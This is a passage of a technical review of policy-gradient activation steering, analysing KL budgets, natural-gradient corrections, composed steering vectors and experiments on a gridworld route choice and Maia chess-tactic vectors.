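One can also find the strength by search instead of using the formula. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steer language-model agents with vectors built from the agents' past successes and failures. They try a fixed list of strengths and use the largest whose measured next-token KL stays within a threshold. This requires no Fisher matrix and doesn't assume that the offset is small. However, it takes extra runs of the network, and the KL at the chosen strength can be well below the budget if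 the candidates are far apart. In their timings, the search took 130 milliseconds, compared with 77 for computing the vector and 71 for processing the prompt.

At the last hidden layer, the true KL rises steadily as α moves away from zero, so exactly one positive strength matches a given budget, provided the offset changes the probabilities. *LEGO-OPD* (2026) proves a similar result for combining the predictions of several language models, but it measures KL in the opposite order, which limits how large a budget any coefficient can reach. It also warns that clipping an approximate coefficient may not give the exact solution.

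At earlier layers, nonlinear units can make the KL rise, fall and rise again as α increases. The largest strength on a list that stays within the budget may then lie beyond smaller ones that exceed it. Increasing α from zero and stopping when the KL first exceeds the budget avoids this, as long as the steps are small enough to detect that point.

 

A KL measured on a sample of observations is an estimate, so a step that stops exactly where the estimate reaches the budget may have a true KL above it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues updated only the final layer of classifiers, stopping at that point succeeded in only about half of their trials. Leaving a 10% margin raised the success rate above 93% at a budget of 0.01.

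### Correcting the direction as well

PGS uses F only to set the length of the offset. The same matrix can also change its direction. Let q be the gradient of the objective with respect to the offset, which v estimates when the policy supplied its own data and γ = 1. The best small offset within the budget solves

maximise q · δ subject to ½ δᵀFδ ≤ ε

At the solution, q must be a multiple of Fδ, since otherwise one could raise the objective without raising the KL. So δ is a multiple of F⁻¹q, and using the whole budget fixes its length:

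δ = √( 2ε / qᵀF⁻¹q ) · F⁻¹q

The predicted gain is q · δ = √(2ε qᵀF⁻¹q). In training, this direction is known as the natural gradient.

Suppose q = (1, 1), ε = 0.1, and F is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. Equal steps along the two coordinates improve the objective equally, but the step along the second produces a hundredth as much KL.

| Direction | Offset | Length | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
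| q | (0.445, 0.445) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| F⁻¹q | (0.0445, 4.45) | 4.45 | 4.49 |

The corrected direction is predicted to give five times the gain, but its offset is seven times as long, and the approximation may fail at that distance. The policy with the 1% action has a curvature of about 0.01 along w, and an offset of 4.45w gives that policy a true KL of 0.57.

The correction would address one weakness of the PGS average, which gives little weight to decisions that the policy makes almost the same way every time. If a decision has two actions with returns of +1 and −1, and the policy picks one of them with probability p, the decision contributes 2p(1 − p) to the gradient and p(1 − p) to the curvature. When separate coordinates control two such decisions, dividing the gradient by the curvature gives 2 for both, so the corrected offset shifts their logits equally. The plain gradient shifts the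 logit of a decision with p = 0.5 about 25 times as much as that of a decision with p = 0.01.

Sampling noise is a serious obstacle because F⁻¹ amplifies it in directions with low curvature. If the true gradient is (1, 0) and a small batch gives (1, 0.1), multiplying by F⁻¹ turns the estimate into (1, 10), which is mostly noise. If a direction has no curvature, the problem is worse because F has no inverse. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Wang and colleagues found that the largest curvature was typically at least 49 million times the smallest.

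To fix this, they add a small constant λ to every curvature before inverting. With λ = 0.1, the example's offset shrinks to a length of 3.18 and its predicted gain to 3.48. They derive a radius within which the quadratic KL is reliable, and this radius shrinks as the smallest curvature does. In a synthetic model, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than this radius, yet the corrected direction almost matched the exact one. The direction can therefore remain useful even when the predicted KL is unreliable, which is another reason to measure the KL separately.

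Poupart and colleagues leave the corrected direction to future work, but they suggest using qᵀF⁻¹q to compare activation sites, since it predicts how much each site can gain from the same KL budget. Unlike the gradient's length, it does not depend on the scale of the activations.

### Adding several offsets

An operator may want to pursue several objectives at once by adding their offsets. For two offsets, the quadratic approximation gives

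KL ≈ ½ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)ᵀF(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) = ε₁ + ε₂ + α₁α₂ v₁ᵀFv₂

The last term depends on how much the two offsets overlap under F. Define the overlap as

c = v₁ᵀFv₂ / √( v₁ᵀFv₁ · v₂ᵀFv₂ )

which lies between −1 and 1. The last term is then 2c√(ε₁ε₂). Three offsets with budgets of 0.1 each and the same overlap c between every pair have a combined KL of 0.3 + 0.6c. That is 0.3 if they do not overlap and 0.9 if they coincide. Opposing offsets can bring the total below 0.3 by partly cancelling one another.

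Overlap under F differs from the ordinary angle between vectors. Two perpendicular vectors that act on different hidden units still overlap completely under F if they raise the same action's logit.

The combined offset may also be too large for the approximation to be accurate. Three copies of the 0.90w offset from the two-action example have a predicted KL of 0.9 and a true KL of 0.79. To return to a total budget of 0.1, one can multiply all the strengths by √(0.1/KL) and then measure the KL again. This factor is 0.58 for a combined KL of 0.3 and 0.33 for 0.9. Poupart and colleagues do not rescale their combined chess vectors, whose measured KL lies between the two predictions.

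### What the budget leaves uncontrolled

Because the action KL is an average, steering can stay within a budget of 0.1 while changing nothing at nine observations out of ten and shifting an action's probability from 50% to 96% at the tenth. Schulman and colleagues prove a guarantee for policy updates that depends on the largest KL at any state. Their method, TRPO, constrains the average instead because a separate constraint for every state is impractical, and they found that the two performed similarly in experiments. But TRPO takes many small steps and collects new data between them, so later steps can correct a bad one, which isn't possible with a single PGS step. An operator who cares about the worst case should inspect the largest KL values as well as the average.

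The budget also applies only to the observations used to calculate it. Suppose nine tenths of the fitted observations are decisions where the policy already takes the favoured action 99% of the time, and the rest are 50/50 choices. With one shared offset along w, a budget of 0.1 gives an offset of 2.43w, and the true KL on the fitted mixture is 0.074. If steering leads the policy to a region where the proportions are reversed, the same offset produces a KL of 0.55. Detecting this increase requires measuring the KL on trajectories of the steered policy too, because held-out data from the original policy has the original proportions.

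Finally, the budget is per decision, and the changes accumulate over a trajectory. The environment's terms cancel in the ratio of the original to the steered trajectory probability, just as they dropped out of the policy gradient. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum over decisions, and averaging over the original policy's trajectories gives

trajectory KL = Σ E[ KL at step t ]

If the KL averages 0.1 per decision, a trajectory of 100 decisions has a KL of 10. A typical trajectory of the original policy is then about 22,000 times less likely under the steered policy. The KL per decision and the KL per trajectory are equal in a chess puzzle scored on a single move, but they can differ greatly for generated text. Azizi and colleagues use a budget of 0.001 per token, which adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens if the KL reaches the budget at every token. A budget of 0.1 per token would add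 up to 50.

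## Controlled experiment: choosing between two routes

Poupart and colleagues first tested PGS on a very small grid, where a network starts on the left and has to reach a goal on the right. A wall blocks the direct path, so the network must go around it through an upper or a lower corridor, each three squares long. The shortest path through either corridor takes four moves. The network has two hidden layers and 484 weights and biases, and it can move up, down, left or right. They trained it only to reach the goal, and after training it took the upper route 43% of the time and the lower route 57%.

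Poupart and colleagues added a preference between the routes only after training the network. A trajectory scores +1 if it reaches the goal by the upper route, −1 if it reaches the goal by the lower one, and a separate fixed score if it fails. Since the network can already follow both routes, steering only has to change the move away from the start square.

### The contrastive methods

They compared PGS with CAA and two other methods that learn from wanted and unwanted examples. One is COAST, which Miao and colleagues designed for robot policies. COAST computes a covariance matrix R for each set of activations, which records how much they vary around their mean in every direction. From R it builds a filter called a conceptor:

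C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and the constant a sets how much variation a direction needs to pass. The filter multiplies a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + a⁻²), so directions with a lot of variation pass almost unchanged and the others shrink towards zero. COAST combines the two filters into one that keeps directions in which the wanted activations vary and the unwanted ones do not. It then blends the original activation with the filtered one, using a weight α between 0 and 1. On ten long kitchen tasks, Miao and colleagues raised one robot policy's success rate from 43% to 80% with COAST, while CAA added four points.

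*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other method, K-Steer, for language models. K-Steer trains a small neural network to recognise behaviours from activations. At run time, it computes the gradient of this classifier's output with respect to the current activation and moves the activation in the direction that makes the wanted label more likely. The direction can therefore differ between observations.

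To adapt these methods to the gridworld, Poupart and colleagues discarded failed trajectories. They labelled every step of the remaining upper-route trajectories as wanted and every step of the lower-route ones as unwanted, and recorded the activations after the second hidden layer. CAA takes the difference between the means of the two sets, COAST fits a conceptor to each set, and K-Steer trains its classifier with equal weight on both classes.

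### Results with tuned strengths

In one test, Poupart and colleagues fitted every method to 20 trajectories sampled from the network, and in another they fitted every method to two demonstrations, one for each route. Both times they chose each method's strength on separate validation data and measured the result on new episodes. They also reversed each intervention to see whether it could favour the lower route. The table gives means and standard deviations over five fitting seeds.

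| Method | Upper route (20 trajectories) | Lower route, reversed (20 trajectories) | Upper route (2 demonstrations) | Lower route, reversed (2 demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Random vector | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| CAA | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| COAST | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
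| K-Steer | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.86 ± 0.11 |
| PGS | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

PGS nearly doubled the use of the upper route, and the same vector with its sign reversed worked about as well for the lower one. CAA and K-Steer did no better than a random vector. Fine-tuning was stronger than PGS in three of the four columns, but its results varied more between seeds. For the upper route, the results of the two methods are too close to tell which is stronger.

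COAST moved the network towards an even split between the two routes, whichever one the experimenters wanted. This could happen if its filter mainly shrinks the activation, since smaller logits give flatter probabilities. The COAST results are also identical in the two tests, including the selected strength and the average path length, even though the data differed, so it is safest to count them as one result.

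PGS had an advantage in this comparison because it added offsets at both hidden layers, while the contrastive methods acted only at the second. In a separate experiment, PGS scored 0.81 ± 0.03 with an offset at the second layer alone, 0.81 with the first alone, and 0.86 with both. The extra layer therefore can't explain PGS's lead of more than 30 percentage points over the contrastive methods. The two-layer version scored 0.82 in the main test rather than 0.86, so differences of a few points between experiments mean little.

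A bigger limitation is that Poupart and colleagues report no action KL for the three contrastive methods, so readers can't tell directly whether a method had a bad direction or too little strength. The selected strengths were small and varied widely. For K-Steer with two demonstrations, the mean was 0.24 and the standard deviation was 0.42. In the original version of K-Steer, Oozeer and colleagues search a range that typically runs from 0.1 to 1,024 and keep the largest strength at which a judge model still rates the text as coherent.

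### What CAA measures in the gridworld

For CAA, at least, the direction appears to be wrong. Since the contrast is zero at the start square, the CAA vector comes entirely from later squares. To reach the goal, the network has to go down from the last square of the upper route and up from the last square of the lower route, which it does with probabilities 0.93 and 0.88 respectively. The upper-route activations therefore contain more of what makes the network go down, so adding the contrast at the start square should favour the downward move, which leads into the lower route.

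The action probabilities that Poupart and colleagues publish for every square give an estimate of the size of this effect. The logits are a linear function of the activation at the second hidden layer, so the average difference in activations gives the average difference in logits. After the start square, the logit for up exceeds the logit for down by an average of about 0.2 on the upper route and 1.5 on the lower. When both averages include the start square, the CAA vector lowers the logit for up relative to down by about 1 for each unit of α.

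At the selected strength of 0.11, this would reduce the use of the upper route from 0.43 to about 0.40, and the reversed vector would reduce the use of the lower route from 0.57 to about 0.54. The measured values are 0.41 and 0.52, so both moved slightly the wrong way, though by less than the standard deviation between seeds. The calculation uses rounded probabilities and assumes that the CAA vector was not rescaled. This effect would also explain why validation favoured small strengths, since larger ones would have made the results worse.

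A negative strength might therefore have steered the network towards the upper route, but only because of the shape of this map. The vector represents where each route leads, and its effect on the first move is incidental, so the same procedure could give a vector with the opposite effect on a map where the routes ended with different moves.

The same uncertainty about sign appears in robotics. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise failing attempts from a robot policy's activations, then used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. They chose each vector's sign by trial. On 6 of 15 simulated tasks, the chosen sign steered towards the side the classifier associated with failure, yet success rose on five of those six, in one case from 19% to 73%. They warn that a direction that separates two outcomes may not cause them.

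### When contrasts can work

The gridworld result applies when the network has no memory and the wanted and unwanted examples have the same observation at the moment of decision. A contrast between the examples can work if either condition fails.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a much larger network that chooses its moves from an image of a maze. It sometimes heads for a piece of cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. During training, the cheese was always near that corner. They recorded the network's activations at the same start square of the same maze, with and without the cheese, and took the difference. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, but adding it had no effect.

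The contrast was nonzero because the images differed in a feature that the network uses to choose. However, the experimenters had to know which feature to change. In the two-route gridworld, the start square looks the same every time, so there is no such feature.

A network with memory may have settled on a route before it reaches the fork. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found that its memory contains predictions of which squares it will step on later. When they added vectors to this memory, marking the shorter of two routes as unused and suggesting the first step of the longer one, the network took the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors. Although the route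 vectors came from classifiers trained on what the network later did, they could control the choice because the plan was already in the activations before the move. The edits also targeted particular squares of the map, which is more precise than adding one offset everywhere.

The activations of some robot policies contain information about the action as well as the observation. Lei and colleagues steered a policy that builds each action by gradually refining random noise. They intervened at the last refinement step, when the action is mostly formed, so a contrast between successful and failed attempts can pick up differences between the actions themselves. CAA raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 62.6%, and the classifier-based vectors raised it to 66.2%. With a random direction, it was 44.0%.

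The result doesn't carry over directly to language models either, because Panickssery and colleagues recorded activations after the model had read the answer. Sampling several answers to one prompt and sorting them by quality would be a closer parallel, since the activations at the end of the prompt are the same whichever answer follows.

Liu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, using medical exam questions and a Llama 3.1 model. Liu built steering vectors from correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, using activations recorded after the answer. A classifier could recognise one kind of failure from these activations with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. On activations from the end of the prompt, its accuracy was only 54.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance.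 None of 29 ways of adding fixed vectors reliably improved the model's answers, though steering changed many of them.

This fits the gridworld explanation, since most of the signal appears only after the model starts to answer. But Liu also found that the failure direction overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer correctly, which could produce the same result. A small nonlinear network trained to edit the activations did raise accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points.

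### Setting the strength from the KL budget

Choosing the strength by its results tests the steering direction but not the KL formula. Poupart and colleagues therefore ran another comparison in which the formula set every strength, with a budget of 0.1 and no tuning on behaviour. It covered PGS and three methods that train on the reward, but not CAA, COAST or K-Steer.

| Method | Numbers stored | Upper route | Measured action KL |
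|---|---|---|---|
| PGS | 32 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
| ReFT | 66 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.097 ± 0.006 |
| LoRA | 76 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.138 ± 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.091 ± 0.002 |

For PGS, the KL on held-out data was within 3% of the requested value. ReFT and fine-tuning were also close. LoRA overshot on average and varied widely because one of its fitted directions had almost no curvature. The gridworld is a fairly easy test of the formula because the policy is nearly evenly split on the choice that matters. It is weak evidence about policies in which steering has to promote a rare action.

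The budget also limits how much the methods could have differed. The original policy takes 4.36 moves per episode on average, so an average KL of 0.1 per move adds up to about 0.44 per episode. If a method used all of this at the start square and left every other square unchanged, it could raise the upper route's probability to about 0.84. Fine-tuning and PGS came close to this limit, so even a better method could not have done much better in this test. The test does show that PGS can get most of the available effect while storing a fifteenth as many numbers as fine-tuning.

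### Where the KL is spent

The published probabilities also show how the change in behaviour is spread over the grid. They are averages over the five seeds for PGS vectors fitted to two demonstrations, with the strength tuned on validation data. The KL values in this table are calculated from these probabilities.

| Square | Original probabilities | Steered probabilities | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | up 0.42, right 0.03, down 0.54 | up 0.73, right 0.07, down 0.19 | 0.31 |
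| Last on the upper route | up 0.05, right 0.01, down 0.93 | up 0.19, right 0.06, down 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Last on the lower route | up 0.88, right 0.05, down 0.07 | up 0.89, right 0.08, down 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Each of the other four | | | about 0.01 |

The simple average of the KL over the seven squares is about 0.07. Weighting the squares by how often the original policy visits them gives about 0.1, and the start square contributes roughly three quarters of this. The KL at the start square, where steering is meant to change the decision, is 0.31, about three times the weighted average. The typical KL there may be somewhat higher, because averaging the probabilities over seeds before computing the KL can only lower it.

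The concentration is desirable here. It arises because the start square is the only close decision. Elsewhere the network already makes the right move about nine times out of ten, so the same offset changes its probabilities less.

Using one offset everywhere has a side effect on the last square of the upper route. The vector makes going up more likely at the start, but it also does so here, where the goal is reached by going down, so the probability of stepping into the goal falls from 0.93 to 0.75. The network still reaches the goal but wastes some moves, which probably explains much of the increase in average path length from 4.36 to 4.51. An intervention that depended on the observation could avoid this.

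### Batch size, baseline and number of updates

More data did not reliably improve PGS. Poupart and colleagues varied the number of trajectories used for fitting and tuned the strength each time:

| Trajectories | PGS, upper route | Fine-tuning, upper route |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.83 ± 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
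| 32 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

Both methods did worse with 8 and 32 trajectories than with 16 or 20. The shared dips suggest a common cause, such as the particular trajectories in those batches or the way the strength was selected. Results varied most between seeds with four trajectories. The two-demonstration test was more consistent, perhaps because its data always contained one example of each route, whereas a small random batch may contain mostly one route.

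The choice of baseline made almost no difference. PGS reached 0.82 with no baseline, with the batch mean subtracted and with standardised returns, and 0.81 with a baseline predicted from the observation. The action KL was about 0.107 in all four cases. The returns are +1 and −1 and the network takes the two routes almost equally often, so the average return is already close to zero and a baseline has little to correct. A reward that was positive on both routes would test the baseline properly.

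PGS also did not improve with repeated updates on the same batch. Its result was 0.86 after one, two, three or five updates and 0.85 after ten. Fine-tuning improved from 0.87 after one update to 0.92 after three, then fell back to 0.87. In this small network, one gradient therefore gives about as good a direction for a fixed offset as several steps on the same data. With three updates, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the PGS result from 0.86 to 0.72, even though the procedure rescales the finished vector to unit length and then tunes its strength.

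## Tests on fixed positions: adding vectors in chess

In the gridworld, one vector served one preference. An operator with several preferences would like to build a vector for each and add together the ones a situation requires. Poupart and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles by building three vectors separately, one for each of three kinds of tactic, and then measuring the network's choices with all three added at once.

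The idea comes from task arithmetic, which adds changes to a network's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned copies of one network on different tasks and subtracted the original weights from each copy. It called each difference a task vector. Adding the task vectors for two image-classification tasks to the original weights gave a single network that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised ones. Adding the vectors for all eight tasks gave a network that kept 91.2%. Most of the task vectors were close to perpendicular to each other, though those for similar tasks, such as reading digits, were less so. The paper suggests that this is why the vectors interfered so little.

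Adding weights and adding activations are related. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) argues that the activations of a network with two task vectors are approximately the sum of the activations of two networks with one task vector each. But *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) notes that methods for combining task vectors do not yet match the specialised networks on every task.

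### The networks and the puzzles

Maia is a family of chess networks that predict the move a human would play, which is often not the best one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine of them, each on 12 million games from one rating band on the website Lichess. Poupart and colleagues mainly used Maia-1500, which was trained on games between players rated close to the site's average of 1525. It picks a move without searching through later moves. The PGS tests used the 2020 networks, but Maia has since had two successors. *Matilda* (2026) describes the latest, Maia-3, as the most accurate predictor of human moves.

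Maia-1500 has six blocks, each with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights around every square of the board. Each block outputs 64 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. After the last block, the policy head computes a logit for every move. Poupart and colleagues removed the illegal moves before applying the softmax.

The puzzles came from the Lichess database and covered three motifs. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* defines a fork as a move that attacks two enemy pieces at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front, and when it moves away, the attacker can capture or threaten the piece behind it.

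For each motif, Poupart and colleagues fitted a PGS vector to 40 puzzles and kept other puzzles for setting the strength and for testing. The reward is 1 if the network plays the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. Each puzzle is a single decision with a known solution, a*, so the expected reward is just the probability of a*. They could therefore compute its gradient exactly, and the vector is the average over puzzles of

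π(a*|o) · ∇_h log π(a*|o)

This makes chess an easy setting for the first half of the method. There are no delayed rewards to assign to earlier decisions, no sampled actions and no importance ratios. The test covers steering many different positions with one offset and adding offsets together.

The offset acts after each of the six blocks and adds one number per channel, the same on all 64 squares. Each block has 64 channels, so one motif takes 6 · 64 = 384 numbers, and three motifs take 1,152. Poupart and colleagues measured the curvature along each vector and set its strength for a KL budget of 0.1. They then added the three vectors at these strengths, without rescaling the sum.

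### Gain and retention

The measure of success is the negative log-likelihood of the solution. For motif m and a set S of active vectors,

L_m(S) = −E[ log π_S(a*|o) ]

averaged over test puzzles with that motif. The gain is the reduction compared with no steering:

g_m(S) = L_m(no vectors) − L_m(S)

The isolated gain averages g_m over the three motifs, with only the motif's own vector active. The composed gain averages it with all three active. Minimum retention is

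R_min = min g_m(S) / g_m({m})

where the minimum runs over the three motifs and over every combination of two or three vectors that includes the motif's own. A value of 1 means that no motif lost any of its isolated gain in any combination.

A gain of 0.4 multiplies the geometric mean of the solution's probability over puzzles by about 1.5 (e^0.4), and a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by about 2.2. With these multipliers, a solution that the network played 20% of the time would be played 30% or 45% of the time.

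The gain does not match the reward exactly. Puzzles where Maia gives the solution a 1% chance barely influence the vector, but they can count heavily in the gain because it uses the logarithm of the probability.

Poupart and colleagues also warn that puzzle likelihood measures a tactical preference rather than playing strength. According to Lichess's notes on the database, every move the player must find, except a checkmate in one, is an "only move", meaning that any other move would considerably worsen the position. Many positions in a real game have several good moves and no tactic to find, and a network steered towards forks might play them where they don't work. The solution's likelihood can also rise without changing which move the network ranks first. Measuring playing strength would require games, or an engine's assessment of the steered network's moves in ordinary positions.

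### Results on Maia-1500

The comparison methods acted on the same six blocks with the same isolated budget. Fine-tuning and LoRA changed the weights of one convolutional layer per block. Poupart and colleagues combined those changes by task arithmetic and applied the ReFT edits in parallel. These three methods made three updates on the fitting puzzles, and PGS made one. The table gives means and standard deviations over five fitting seeds.

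| Method | Numbers stored | Isolated gain | Composed gain | Minimum retention | Composed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 ± 0.007 | 0.761 ± 0.012 | 1.494 ± 0.023 | 0.661 ± 0.014 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 ± 0.013 | 0.803 ± 0.023 | 1.556 ± 0.042 | 0.658 ± 0.015 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 ± 0.012 | 0.807 ± 0.020 | 1.576 ± 0.028 | 0.670 ± 0.012 |
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.403 ± 0.005 | 0.804 ± 0.014 | 1.528 ± 0.011 | 0.689 ± 0.019 |

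(Other tables in the paper give a composed gain of 0.805 and a composed KL of 0.690 for the same PGS setting.)

PGS had the highest isolated gain. Its composed gain is indistinguishable from that of LoRA or fine-tuning, although fine-tuning stores 576 times as many numbers. For every method, adding the other vectors raised the gain on each motif. The comparison has no random vector or contrastive method, so it doesn't test where a good direction comes from, as the gridworld experiment did.

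Poupart and colleagues repeated the experiment on Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, which imitate weaker and stronger players.

| Network | Method | Isolated gain | Composed gain | Minimum retention | Composed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | ReFT | 0.449 | 0.919 | 1.557 | 0.661 |
| Maia-1100 | LoRA | 0.445 | 0.928 | 1.580 | 0.642 |
| Maia-1100 | Fine-tuning | 0.444 | 0.931 | 1.585 | 0.661 |
| Maia-1100 | PGS | 0.425 | 0.897 | 1.570 | 0.644 |
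| Maia-1900 | ReFT | 0.428 | 0.933 | 1.608 | 0.690 |
| Maia-1900 | LoRA | 0.414 | 0.917 | 1.567 | 0.702 |
| Maia-1900 | Fine-tuning | 0.412 | 0.911 | 1.575 | 0.706 |
| Maia-1900 | PGS | 0.418 | 0.928 | 1.608 | 0.624 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the network. PGS has the lowest isolated and composed gain on Maia-1100. On Maia-1900, it is second to ReFT on both and has the lowest composed KL of the four methods. ReFT has the lowest composed gain on Maia-1500 and the highest on Maia-1900. Across networks, all four methods perform about equally well, so PGS's main advantage here is its small size.

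### Do the three vectors do different things?

Poupart and colleagues conclude that compatible tactical objectives "accumulate constructively". But retention above 1 doesn't show that the vectors contain three different skills, because adding three copies of one vector would triple its strength and could produce the same result.

The composed KL suggests that the vectors overlap substantially. Under the quadratic approximation, three offsets with a KL of 0.1 each have a combined KL of 0.3 + 0.6c, where c is their average overlap under the Fisher matrix. A composed KL of 0.689 gives c ≈ 0.65, assuming that each vector alone uses exactly its budget. If the approximation is off by a fifth, c could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.60 to 0.62 for ReFT, LoRA and fine-tuning, so the overlap probably comes from the puzzles rather than from PGS.

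There is good reason to expect a shared direction, because all three rewards favour the one strong move in a position where the players Maia imitates might miss it. A vector that shifted Maia from the typical human move towards the strong one would raise the reward on all three motifs. A vector that made Maia prefer forcing moves, such as checks and captures, might do the same.

The motif labels are also imprecise. A copy of the database on Hugging Face includes a puzzle labelled as both a pin and a skewer. About 85% of Lichess puzzles require more than one move, so the scored move in a puzzle labelled as a fork may only prepare the fork.

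A second calculation estimates how much each vector contributes to the other motifs. Let Δ_a be the change that steering makes to the logit of move a. Then, at any position,

gain + KL = Δ_solution − Σ π(a) · Δ_a

The right-hand side, or logit advantage, is the rise in the solution's logit minus the average rise over all legal moves, weighted by the original policy's probabilities. The equation is exact because the softmax's normalising term has opposite signs in the gain and the KL, so it cancels. In the earlier two-action example, raising the upper route's probability from 0.43 to 0.65 gives a gain of 0.41 and a KL of 0.10, which add up to the logit advantage of 0.57 · 0.90 = 0.51.

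For PGS on Maia-1500, a motif's own vector gives a logit advantage of about 0.403 + 0.1 = 0.50. All three vectors together give 0.804 + 0.689 = 1.49, about three times as much. If the logit changes are additive, each motif benefits about as much from either of the other vectors as from its own, so the "fork vector" is hardly more specific to forks than the pin vector is.

The logit changes are unlikely to add exactly, because the offsets pass through nonlinear layers. When Poupart and colleagues fitted PGS with ten updates instead of one, the same ratio was 3.4, which would mean that the other vectors helped more than a motif's own vector. That is implausible, so either the changes don't add exactly or the isolated KL differed from 0.1. The calculation supports a large shared component but doesn't determine its exact size.

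Two further experiments fit the same explanation. The first varied the number of fitting puzzles:

| Puzzles per motif | Isolated gain | Composed gain | Composed KL | Implied overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.360 ± 0.030 | 0.725 ± 0.082 | 0.583 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.385 ± 0.011 | 0.785 ± 0.017 | 0.642 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.396 ± 0.007 | 0.793 ± 0.013 | 0.674 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.403 ± 0.005 | 0.805 ± 0.014 | 0.690 | 0.65 |
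| 80 | 0.404 ± 0.006 | 0.801 ± 0.014 | 0.702 | 0.67 |

Five puzzles give about nine tenths of the isolated gain from forty. Five examples seem too few to teach a network to find forks, so the vector probably amplifies something Maia already computes. The implied overlap, calculated from the composed KL as before, grows with more data. This would happen if the vectors shared one useful direction and small batches added different noise to each.

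The second experiment increased the number of updates from one to ten. This lowered the isolated gain of PGS from 0.403 to 0.380 but raised its composed gain to 0.852 and its composed KL to 0.785. By the same calculation, the vectors also overlapped more. The fine-tuning results hardly changed.

### The missing comparison at equal KL

The composed policy's KL from the original policy is 0.689, nearly seven times the 0.1 of each single-vector policy. Comparing their gains therefore can't separate the effect of combining vectors from the effect of steering harder. Separating them would require testing a single vector scaled up to a KL of 0.689 or the three-vector sum scaled down to 0.1, and the reported tables include neither test.

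The logit advantage gives a rough prediction for both. Under the quadratic approximation, a single vector reaches a KL of 0.689 at √6.89 ≈ 2.62 times its original strength. If its logit advantage grows in proportion, its gain would be 0.503 · 2.62 − 0.689 ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the sum. Scaling the sum down to a KL of 0.1 would give a gain of about 0.47, compared with 0.40 for a motif's own vector.

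If measurements confirmed these numbers, composing the vectors would have a benefit beyond taking a larger step. That benefit could come from averaging, in which the useful part the vectors share adds up while their differences partly cancel and so cause less KL. A single vector fitted to all 120 puzzles might then do just as well, leaving little reason to build three. If instead one scaled-up vector matched the composed gain of 0.80, the apparent benefit of composition would come entirely from the extra strength.

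The simplest additional test would measure the effect of each vector alone on every motif. If the fork vector made pin and skewer solutions more likely by as much as it did fork solutions, the vectors would be interchangeable. If each vector worked mainly on its own motif, the calculation above would be wrong and the case for separate tactical controls would be much stronger.

Adding vectors without rescaling them also reaches a limit. A fourth vector with the same properties would raise the logit advantage to about 2.0 and the KL to about 1.2, leaving the gain at about 0.8, the same as with three. Combining many such vectors would require a rule for reducing their strengths. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, multiply the sum of task vectors by a factor chosen on validation data.

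Their 98.9% retention is not directly comparable with the 153% in chess. Each of their task vectors reproduces a fully fine-tuned network, which leaves little room for improvement on its own task. The chess vectors are deliberately small steps, so moving further in a useful direction can raise the gain.

### Early and late blocks

Poupart and colleagues also restricted the offsets to some of the six blocks. Each vector kept a total isolated budget of 0.1, however many blocks it used.

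| PGS offset applied at | Isolated gain | Composed gain | Minimum retention | Composed KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.417 | 0.765 | 1.526 | 0.719 |
| First two | 0.399 | 0.759 | 1.545 | 0.683 |
| First four | 0.405 | 0.796 | 1.542 | 0.686 |
| All six | 0.403 | 0.805 | 1.527 | 0.690 |
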